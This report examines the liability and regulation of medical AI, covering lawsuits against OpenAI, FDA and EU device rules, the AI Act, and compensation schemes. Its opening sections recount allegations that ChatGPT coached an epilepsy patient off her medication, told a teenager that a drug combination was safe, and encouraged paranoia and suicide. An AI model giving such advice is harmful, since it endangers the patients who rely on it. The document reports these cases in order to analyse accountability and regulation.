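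The case began with a question about treatment, but the symptoms she later reported raised a diagnostic question, whether her brain was adjusting or her seizures were returning. *The New York Times* found that she raised concerns about the taper at least 158 times. Cox Media Group's *Family sues OpenAI, CEO Sam Altman over woman’s death* (2026) reports that the chatbot sometimes told her to talk to her doctors and trust them, but mostly did not. OpenAI could cite that advice in its defence. Her parents could answer that such advice does little good if the next message contradicts it.

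Her neurologist said he would not have considered reducing the drug and that advising her to stop it would have been malpractice, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. A doctor who wrote that tapering schedule would probably have had little defence. But the malpractice standard does not automatically apply to a software company, which is one reason her parents also claim negligence, defective design and unlicensed practice.

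The family's most original argument relies on OpenAI's rules for its models. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that those rules forbid reproducing copyrighted text whatever the user asks, but treat guidance against regulated medical advice as less binding. The family says OpenAI could have prohibited advice on prescription drugs just as strictly. The copyright rule shows that OpenAI knew how to write a firm rule, but not that a firm rule on medicines would be safer overall. A chatbot that refused to discuss any prescription drug could not warn someone that suddenly stopping the epilepsy drug lamotrigine is dangerous.

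OpenAI called the case "an incredibly heartbreaking situation". It said Wan had used an older model that is no longer available, and that newer ones are better at recognising when someone needs urgent attention. It removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT on 13 February, the day after her estimated death. The improvement matters for future users but does not resolve a claim about what the old model did. The company had not yet responded in court when the suit became public.

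### The states' suits, and the rulings so far

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI on 14 October, and seven other states filed separate suits the same day. KSAT's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) reports that Iowa's suit mainly concerns harm to children and alleges that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged paranoia, violence and suicide. HPPR's *Kansas attorney general and others move to sue OpenAI in state courts* (2026) adds that the suit cites parents who say ChatGPT told their teenage son that a combination of drugs was safe, and that he died after taking it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes a similar claim before a San Francisco court, in which the family of a student named Samuel Nelson alleges that the chatbot recommended mixing Xanax with kratom,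 a herbal drug, on the day he overdosed.

The states accuse OpenAI of violating consumer protection law by misleading the public about safety. They want financial penalties and changes to its safety practices, according to TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns*. A state can win such a suit without proving what caused a particular person's death, but penalties usually go to the state rather than to injured patients. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving them.

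The rulings so far are mostly about procedure. In *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a California Superior Court judge ordered on 3 February that a group of suits against OpenAI be handled together in San Francisco. National Law Review reports that there are twelve suits, mainly about psychological harm, including suicide. In April a federal judge refused to dismiss or pause a suit over a man who killed his mother and himself. The question was whether related cases in state court should go first, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). Neither judge decided whether ChatGPT was defective or caused anyone's death.

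OpenAI's filings in other suits suggest how it might defend itself in the medical ones. In October it told a Florida court that ChatGPT cannot count as a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). In November it argued in California that it does not have a psychotherapist's duty to warn the authorities about threats of violence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). In a case about a 16-year-old's suicide, it blamed his misuse of ChatGPT (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*).

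If courts accepted all three arguments in medical cases, chatbot users would have almost nobody to hold responsible. The company would be neither a manufacturer nor a professional, and a patient who followed the advice would have misused the software. The misuse argument is the weakest for health questions. OpenAI says that hundreds of millions of people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, and it built ChatGPT Health for them, so it can hardly call such questions unforeseeable.

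### Insurance, institutions and compensation funds

Doctronic's malpractice insurance covers its prescribing AI, but a program has no money and can't be sued, so in practice the policy insures the company. This lets an injured patient collect even if a young company has spent its funds. An insurer may also demand safety checks before issuing a policy.

The price is hard to set. Suppose one in five patients who suffer serious harm wins compensation, and the average award is $500,000. If the AI seriously harms one patient in 10,000, the insurer needs $10 per renewal to cover its payments. After 1,250 patients with no serious injury, the true rate could still be as high as 0.24%, in which case the insurer would need $240 per renewal. A cautious insurer may also cap its total payout, because a bad update could bring many claims in the same week.

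Another proposal is to hold the institution that deploys the AI liable. The American Medical Association's policy is that an organisation that requires doctors to use a system should be liable if the requirement prevents them from reducing the risk. This suits AI controlled by health systems, and a hospital has more power than any single doctor to make a vendor share the cost. The association has an interest in moving liability away from its members, but it is right that the institution has control in these cases. Small hospitals would suffer most, since they have the least money to test what they buy.

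No-fault compensation would remove the need to establish who was to blame. Since the 1980s, the United States has paid people injured by certain vaccines from a fund financed by a small tax on each dose. In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) argue that AI strengthens the case for such schemes because it makes fault hard to trace. Under such a scheme, Ruth would not need to prove that her doctor, the hospital or the developer was careless.

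Ruth would still have to show that the missed diagnosis harmed her, which is harder than showing that a vaccine did. A person who has a severe allergic reaction minutes after an injection was usually well beforehand. Ruth already had an infection, so the fund would have to estimate how much of her kidney damage came from the delay. A fund also gives companies little reason to improve their products unless those with more dangerous ones pay more into it.

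Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would move liability in opposite directions. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act would protect developers from many lawsuits when a professional such as a doctor uses their AI with a client, if the developers publish details of how the system works and where it fails. The AI LEAD Act, from Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley, would define AI systems as products, let injured people sue developers under federal law, and stop companies from using their terms of service to escape liability.

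The RISE Act would make the clinician's bind worse, because a doctor could know exactly how a system fails and still be unable to recognise a failure in the patient in front of her. The AI LEAD Act would settle OpenAI's argument in Florida over products. Neither act would guarantee that Ruth could prove causation. According to the attorney general of Kansas, quoted by HPPR, Congress has received more than 150 bills on AI, and the vast majority have not had a committee vote.

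### What a patient must prove in the European Union

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI, as a product, whether it is built into a machine, installed on a phone or supplied over the internet. The directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products remain under the 1985 rules, although a substantial update may bring one under the new directive.

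If Ruth lived in Germany and sued the maker of a diagnostic program, she would have to prove three things:

1. She suffered damage of a kind the directive covers, which includes physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm.
2. The program was defective, meaning that it did not provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.
3. The defect caused the damage.

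She would not have to prove that the company was careless. A court could also help her with the second and third points. If her evidence made her claim plausible, the court could order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court would presume that the program was defective if the company refused, if the program broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if it obviously malfunctioned in normal use.

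Another presumption may matter most for AI. If technical complexity would make it excessively difficult for Ruth to prove a defect or its link to her injury, even after disclosure, she need only show that the defect or link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company can try to prove otherwise. She could perhaps show that the program missed sepsis unusually often in older patients without having to explain why. She would have more trouble showing that it caused her kidney failure, because the infection could have caused it even with prompt treatment.

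The company also could not rely on a term that makes users accept all the risk. A court may reduce Ruth's award if she was partly at fault, for example if she ignored a clear warning to go to hospital. The company would owe her the same amount even if her doctor was careless too. It would have to pay her first and then try to recover a share from the doctor.

If a patient sues over a chatbot's wrong diagnosis, the company could still argue that its software worked and only the information was wrong. A column in a newspaper published by the Austrian company Krone told readers to leave grated horseradish on a painful joint for two to five hours, when the author meant minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction and sued. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled that the bad advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive likewise says that information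 is not a product. The company's argument seems weak for a program whose function is to produce the advice, but no court has yet applied the new directive to such a program.

The directive does not cover services, so German negligence law would still govern a claim that Ruth's doctor was careless or that the hospital chose a bad threshold. The European Commission proposed a separate AI liability directive to make some negligence claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. A European patient may therefore find it easier to sue the maker of a ward's sepsis model than the hospital whose choice of threshold determined how many cases the model would miss.

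## How do regulators treat each placement?

American law treats diagnostic software differently depending on who reads its output. In 2016 Congress exempted some software for clinicians from regulation as a medical device, on the theory that a professional can check its recommendations. Software for patients got no such exemption. But general chatbots answer medical questions without FDA review, and many hospitals score their patients with models the FDA has never examined.

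### When software for clinicians is not a device

Whether AI is a medical device depends mainly on its intended use. The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) explains that AI falls under the FDA's device rules if its maker intends it for diagnosing, curing, mitigating, treating or preventing disease. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some decision support from that definition. To qualify, software must meet four conditions:

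1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals from a diagnostic test or a device such as a heart monitor.
2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It gives its support or recommendations to a health care professional.
4. It lets that professional review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she need not rely primarily on the software.

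The first condition keeps software that reads mammograms, retinal photographs or electrocardiograms under the FDA's control. The program that Ruth's emergency doctor used works from typed findings, so it could meet the first three conditions. It would meet the fourth only if it showed the doctor why it had listed sepsis and the doctor had time to consider the reasons.

The fourth condition assumes that a doctor who can see the reasons will judge them well. But in the dermatology study by Chanda and colleagues, a seemingly relevant citation often persuaded physicians to give up a right answer. A program can therefore satisfy the law by showing its sources and still mislead the doctor who reads them.

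Software for patients always fails the third condition, because no health care professional receives its advice. If a company sold Ruth the same program that her doctor used, it would be a device when Ruth used it, even if it was exempt when her doctor did.

### How a chatbot can avoid review

Software can count as a medical device and still not be reviewed. The FDA has long declined to enforce its device rules for low-risk software that uses a checklist of symptoms to suggest possible conditions and advise when to see a doctor. It calls this "enforcement discretion" and could reverse it without a new law. It does review some AI that patients use themselves, and in 2018 it authorised the Apple Watch feature that warns wearers of an irregular heartbeat.

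A general chatbot can also avoid medical device review through its stated purpose. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment. The FDA can look beyond such a statement to a company's advertising and how people use the product, but so far it has not required general chatbots to go through this review.

Because regulation depends on a product's stated purpose, companies can benefit from being vague about it. A company that markets a tool specifically for diagnosing ear infections has to prove to the FDA that it works. But a company whose chatbot discusses ear infections among many other topics can say that it offers only information, even though parents may rely on both products in the same way.

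### What changed in January 2026

On 6 January, the day before OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, the FDA revised its guidance on both decision support and general wellness products. The revisions narrowed what the agency will act against but did not change the statute.

The FDA's 2022 guidance on decision support generally treated software as a device if it gave a clinician one specific recommendation, while software that offered several options could be exempt. This encouraged designers to add options that nobody needed. The FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the conditions for exemption. That is sensible when a patient plainly needs one particular vaccine, but riskier when the software wrongly treats one option as the only appropriate one, because the doctor is shown nothing to compare it with.

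Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA still considers the fourth condition, whether a health care professional can independently evaluate the software's output. This makes urgent alerts hard to exempt, because a nurse with a deteriorating patient has little time to examine a model's reasoning.

The wellness guidance mostly affects wearable devices. In July 2025 the FDA had warned the company Whoop that its blood pressure feature was an unauthorised device. Under the new guidance, a non-invasive sensor that estimates blood pressure can be a wellness product if its maker sells it only for wellness and makes no claims about disease. The product may suggest that a user see a professional about an unusual reading, but may not name an illness. A user who gets that suggestion may ask a chatbot which illness the reading could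 indicate.

### The FDA's two axes

In August the FDA published the discussion paper *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, with 26 questions for the public. The paper is not guidance, and the FDA left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the ideas.

The FDA has little experience with devices that use generative AI. It has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, but most do not use generative AI, according to MedTech Dive. MedTech Dive later reported that none on the market used generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) points to a possible exception, UpDoc, which the FDA cleared in December 2025. UpDoc talks to patients through an LLM, but a fixed protocol determines what it does, so whether it counts may depend on how such use is defined.

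The FDA would assess each function of a device on two axes. The first is how independently the function acts: giving information, directing someone to act, acting under a clinician's supervision, or acting alone. The second is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output, from limited to severe. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get devices through the FDA, reports several of the agency's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on a poison ivy rash ranks low, while advice on whether to go to hospital with chest pain ranks high, although it is only information. Software that prescribes antibiotics by itself for confirmed strep throat ranks below software that starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke by itself.

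The FDA did not place Ruth's three systems, and some of them may not be devices at all. Its reasoning suggests roughly these positions:

| System | How independently it acts | Harm if it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot that tells Ruth to wait until morning | Directs action, and no clinician checks it | Severe, because she may have untreated sepsis |
| Program that gives her doctor a list of causes | Gives information, or directs action if it tells the doctor which test to order | Severe if sepsis is missing, though the doctor may think of it herself |
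| Ward model that alerts a nurse | Gives information as a score and directs action as an alert; it would act if the hospital let it order blood tests | Severe if it misses sepsis, usually limited for one false alarm |

All three could contribute to a death from sepsis, so they differ mainly on the first axis. The ward model is hard to place on that axis because when it misses a case, no alert appears and no output directs anyone to act. The danger is that nurses take the lack of an alert to mean that Ruth is safe.

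### Is advice to patients riskier?

The FDA would place a chatbot on the first axis by how specific, personal and action-oriented its advice is, even if the advice avoids words such as "should" and "recommend". According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a line such as "talk to your doctor" might not make the rest of the answer less directive. A conversation can also start with facts about fever and end with an instruction to stay at home, so the agency is considering how to assess whole conversations as well as single replies.

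The FDA left open whether advice to patients is inherently riskier than the same advice to professionals. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Seeks Public Input on Regulatory Framework for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) summarises the main argument that it is riskier, which is that people without medical training are less able to spot an error. The Oxford trial supports this, because its participants struggled to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Doctors using AI do not reliably catch its errors either, but they can at least examine the patient.

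The risk depends only partly on the reader's training, though. Ruth's doctor might harm a patient by following bad advice about a powerful drug that Ruth could not have obtained. Bad advice might not harm Ruth if her daughter took her to hospital anyway.

Explaining a cholesterol result and judging chest pain carry very different risks, so a fixed penalty for every answer to a patient would be crude.

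The FDA proposes to count both overstating and understating urgency as errors when software advises people how soon they need care. A chatbot that sent everyone to hospital would never miss an emergency, but it would frighten people, fill waiting rooms and eventually lead users to ignore it.

### Testing software as examiners test clinicians

Nobody can test a chatbot on every sentence a patient might type. The FDA proposes an approach that resembles the training of doctors, in which examiners also test only a sample of what doctors will face. The agency cites one of the licensing proposals described earlier but would keep the process within device law.

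The first stage is benchmarking, or testing outside the clinic. The law firm Wilson Sonsini describes three areas that every device would have to cover:

- **Safety:** does it avoid dangerous behaviour, such as reassuring someone whose symptoms are getting worse?
- **Clinical proficiency:** can it do its job, including asking for missing facts?
- **Generalisability:** does it still work when patients phrase things differently, or speak with another accent?

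Software that carries out several steps by itself would face further tests. The company would have to test the finished product rather than the underlying LLM, because instructions, reference sources and screen design can all change the advice. In the ChatGPT Health test, the crisis banner disappeared when the researchers added normal blood results, a fault that a test of medical knowledge alone could miss.

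In the second stage, a company would confirm the device's performance under realistic conditions. From least to most demanding, the company could test the device on past patients' data, run it silently alongside normal care, have it interview actors playing patients, ask clinicians to judge its work on real cases, or run a prospective study. Only some devices would need a prospective study. The Kenyan trial is a reason to worry about stopping short of one, because better notes there did not clearly lead to better recoveries.

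Two of the FDA's questions bear on who should control diagnostic AI. It asks whether tests should sometimes evaluate the clinician and the AI together. For a tool used by clinicians they surely should, because a doctor can mishandle a good answer or correct a bad one. The FDA also asks whether to compare a device with what would happen without it, which might be a delayed appointment or no care. That comparison would favour chatbots for people with no doctor nearby, but a company may be unable to limit its chatbot to them.

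### Less proof before release, more checks after?

The FDA is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before release if a company monitors its device closely afterwards. The company might repeat the benchmarks on a schedule, have independent clinicians review samples of real conversations, and watch for declining performance. These checks would also help when the maker of the underlying LLM changes the model without the device company's agreement.

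Innolitics, a consultancy whose clients would save money under this exchange, strongly supports it. It argues that a study before release tests one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a small company, while monitoring catches failures that nobody predicted. The point about unpredicted failures is sound, since small pilots like Utah's can easily miss rare harms.

The weakness is that the first users bear the risk while the company collects the evidence. That may be acceptable for AI that recommends acne cream, but less so for AI that detects sepsis. Monitoring is also easier in a hospital, which can look up what happened to a patient after an alert. If a chatbot tells Ruth to rest and she never logs in again, neither the company nor clinicians who review the conversation can tell whether she recovered, went to hospital or died. Because outcomes are hardest to follow up with patient-held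 AI, the case for thorough testing before release is strongest there.

### What the comments dispute

The FDA received more than 500 comments by the October deadline, according to *GenAI*, from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the comments came from patients, health care providers and device companies. Almost everyone in this debate, including the American Medical Association (AMA), endorses "risk-based" oversight, but they disagree about what that phrase commits the FDA to.

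One question is how far the FDA's authority extends. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two axes but opposes applying them to software that is not legally a device. The Chamber, which represents model developers as well as device makers, warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay useful tools and drive away investment. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) points out that the FDA did not say which generative functions are devices, or how the two axes relate to its existing risk classes. A company could therefore determine that its chatbot is high-risk and still not know whether the FDA regulates it.

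Lawyers also disagree about whether the plan needs Congress. FDA Law Blog's *Regulating a Moving Target* says that monitoring after release may need new powers, but that the proposed testing before release appears to fit existing procedures. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* (2026) predicts that the approach would almost certainly require new legislation. If new legislation is needed, companies could wait years for binding rules.

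Another dispute is over who should check diagnostic AI. The FDA asked whether outside organisations could hold secret test data or run some of the tests. In an earlier consultation, the device makers' association AdvaMed objected to third-party laboratories because it thought they might duplicate the FDA's work and misjudge products they did not understand, according to RAPS's *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach*. But a company that designs its own tests has an interest in passing them. Hospitals have pressed for more attention to devices already in use. The trade magazine 24x7 reports that the American Hospital Association sees gaps in the FDA's monitoring of AI devices' performance.

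### How a ward model can avoid the FDA

The gap is wider for health-system AI. The FDA's 2022 guidance lists software that detects sepsis and sends an alarm as an example of a device. In April 2024 the agency authorised Sepsis ImmunoScore, made by Prenosis, after reviewing evidence of how well it worked. Yet Epic released both of its sepsis models, which have much the same purpose, without FDA clearance, and hundreds of hospitals adopted them.

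A health-record company can argue that its model only supports clinicians who can review the patient's data for themselves. The FDA has limited staff and has rarely challenged such claims. A hospital that builds its own model isn't selling it, and the FDA has traditionally concentrated on companies that sell devices. Federal law also lets licensed practitioners make devices solely for use in their own practice without registering as manufacturers. Congress probably did not have in mind a hospital group scoring hundreds of thousands of patients when it wrote that exemption.

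Hospitals have a reasonable argument against sending every model to the FDA. They adjust thresholds to their own patients and may need to fix a failing model within days. National clearance would also show little about how well a model works on a particular ward, since the positive predictive value of Epic's rebuilt model varied widely between hospitals. But because hospitals can adjust their models, they have reason to check the results locally, and many still don't do this for every model.

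### Do the other federal rules fill the gap?

Two federal rules apply to models that the FDA does not review. One comes from ONC, which certifies health record systems. Since January 2025, this rule has required companies with certified systems to give hospitals 31 items of information about any predictive model they supply, including its purpose, the data behind it, the results of any outside testing and its known risks. The companies must also publish a summary of how they manage those risks.

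The rule requires companies to disclose information about their models but sets no minimum accuracy. A company can still supply a model after reporting that nobody has tested it at another hospital. The duty falls on the health-record company, so a hospital that builds its own model can demand the information only from its own staff. The duty may also end, because ONC proposed removing it in December 2025 as part of a wider programme of deregulation.

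The other is the 2024 rule against discrimination through decision tools, most of which is still in force. It covers tools that hospitals and insurers buy or build, whether or not the FDA has cleared them. Hospitals and insurers must look for tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and then try to reduce the risk of discrimination.

That duty leaves a large gap. The cost-predicting model that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did not use race as an input, so a hospital that searched only for tools that did would have missed it. The rule's general ban on discrimination could still apply, but someone would first have to discover the problem. The rule also does not require a model to work, so it may not cover a useless sepsis model that fails equally often for every group.

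### Europe regulates doctors' software too

The European Union has no exemption like the American one for software whose reasoning a doctor can check. Its Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in at least class IIa, and in a higher class if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. Before sale, the software must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a government. The program that might escape FDA regulation because Ruth's doctor can review its reasons would therefore need outside assessment in Germany.

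Chatbots are difficult to regulate in Europe, as in America, because whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the purpose its maker gives it. A company can argue that its chatbot is not a device by presenting it as a source of general information.

A European hospital may build a device for its own patients without going through a notified body, but it must document how it made the device, review experience with it, and justify why no equivalent product on the market would meet its patients' needs. It generally may not pass the device to another organisation. An inspector can check whether the hospital met these conditions, but may have nothing comparable to check for an American hospital's in-house model.

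The AI Act adds a second set of duties. It classes a medical device that uses AI as high-risk if the device needs a notified body's assessment, which covers most diagnostic AI. The maker must manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs, and design the system so that a person can oversee it and stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals that use the system must assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and monitor how it performs. The Act regulates hospitals more than American device law does, but a trained overseer with 30 seconds per case will still struggle to oversee the system properly.

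The high-risk duties now start later than the EU first planned:

| Start date | What it covers | Medical examples |
|---|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | Uses that the AI Act lists by name | Emergency triage of patients, deciding who is eligible for public health services, pricing health insurance |
| 2 August 2028 | AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover | Diagnostic software that needs a notified body's assessment |

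Diagnostic software remains regulated during the delay because the medical device rules still apply. The delay mainly postpones the duties on data, oversight and hospitals. Software that sorts patients in an emergency department could fall into both rows and need two sets of paperwork. Companies can combine much of it, but many still complain of duplication. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed moving medical devices to a part of the AI Act under which most of the high-risk duties would not apply to them directly. That would make compliance simpler for makers, but it could remove the duties on hospitals unless the EU wrote them into the device rules.

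### Britain is still writing its rules

Great Britain's device rules derive from older EU law and put much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where makers declare that their own products comply. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) plans to move more software into higher classes that need outside assessment. It also runs the AI Airlock, where it and companies try out ways of testing products that fit the current rules poorly. In September 2025 it set up a National Commission on the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to advise on a new framework.

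The MHRA also wants to rely more on approvals from trusted regulators abroad, including the FDA. That would save companies from repeating assessments, and British patients might get good products sooner. But the MHRA would have no American assessment to rely on for software the FDA never examined, such as a sepsis model used on American wards as exempt decision support.

England already has one safeguard that applies to the institution. NHS standards require an organisation that introduces health software to assess the hazards in its own setting and to make a suitably trained clinician responsible for that work. A hospital that turned on a sepsis model would have to consider what happens when the nurse who receives the alerts is on her break. The standards cover software whether or not it is a medical device, so a supplier could not avoid the hospital's assessment by saying that its product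 only provides information.
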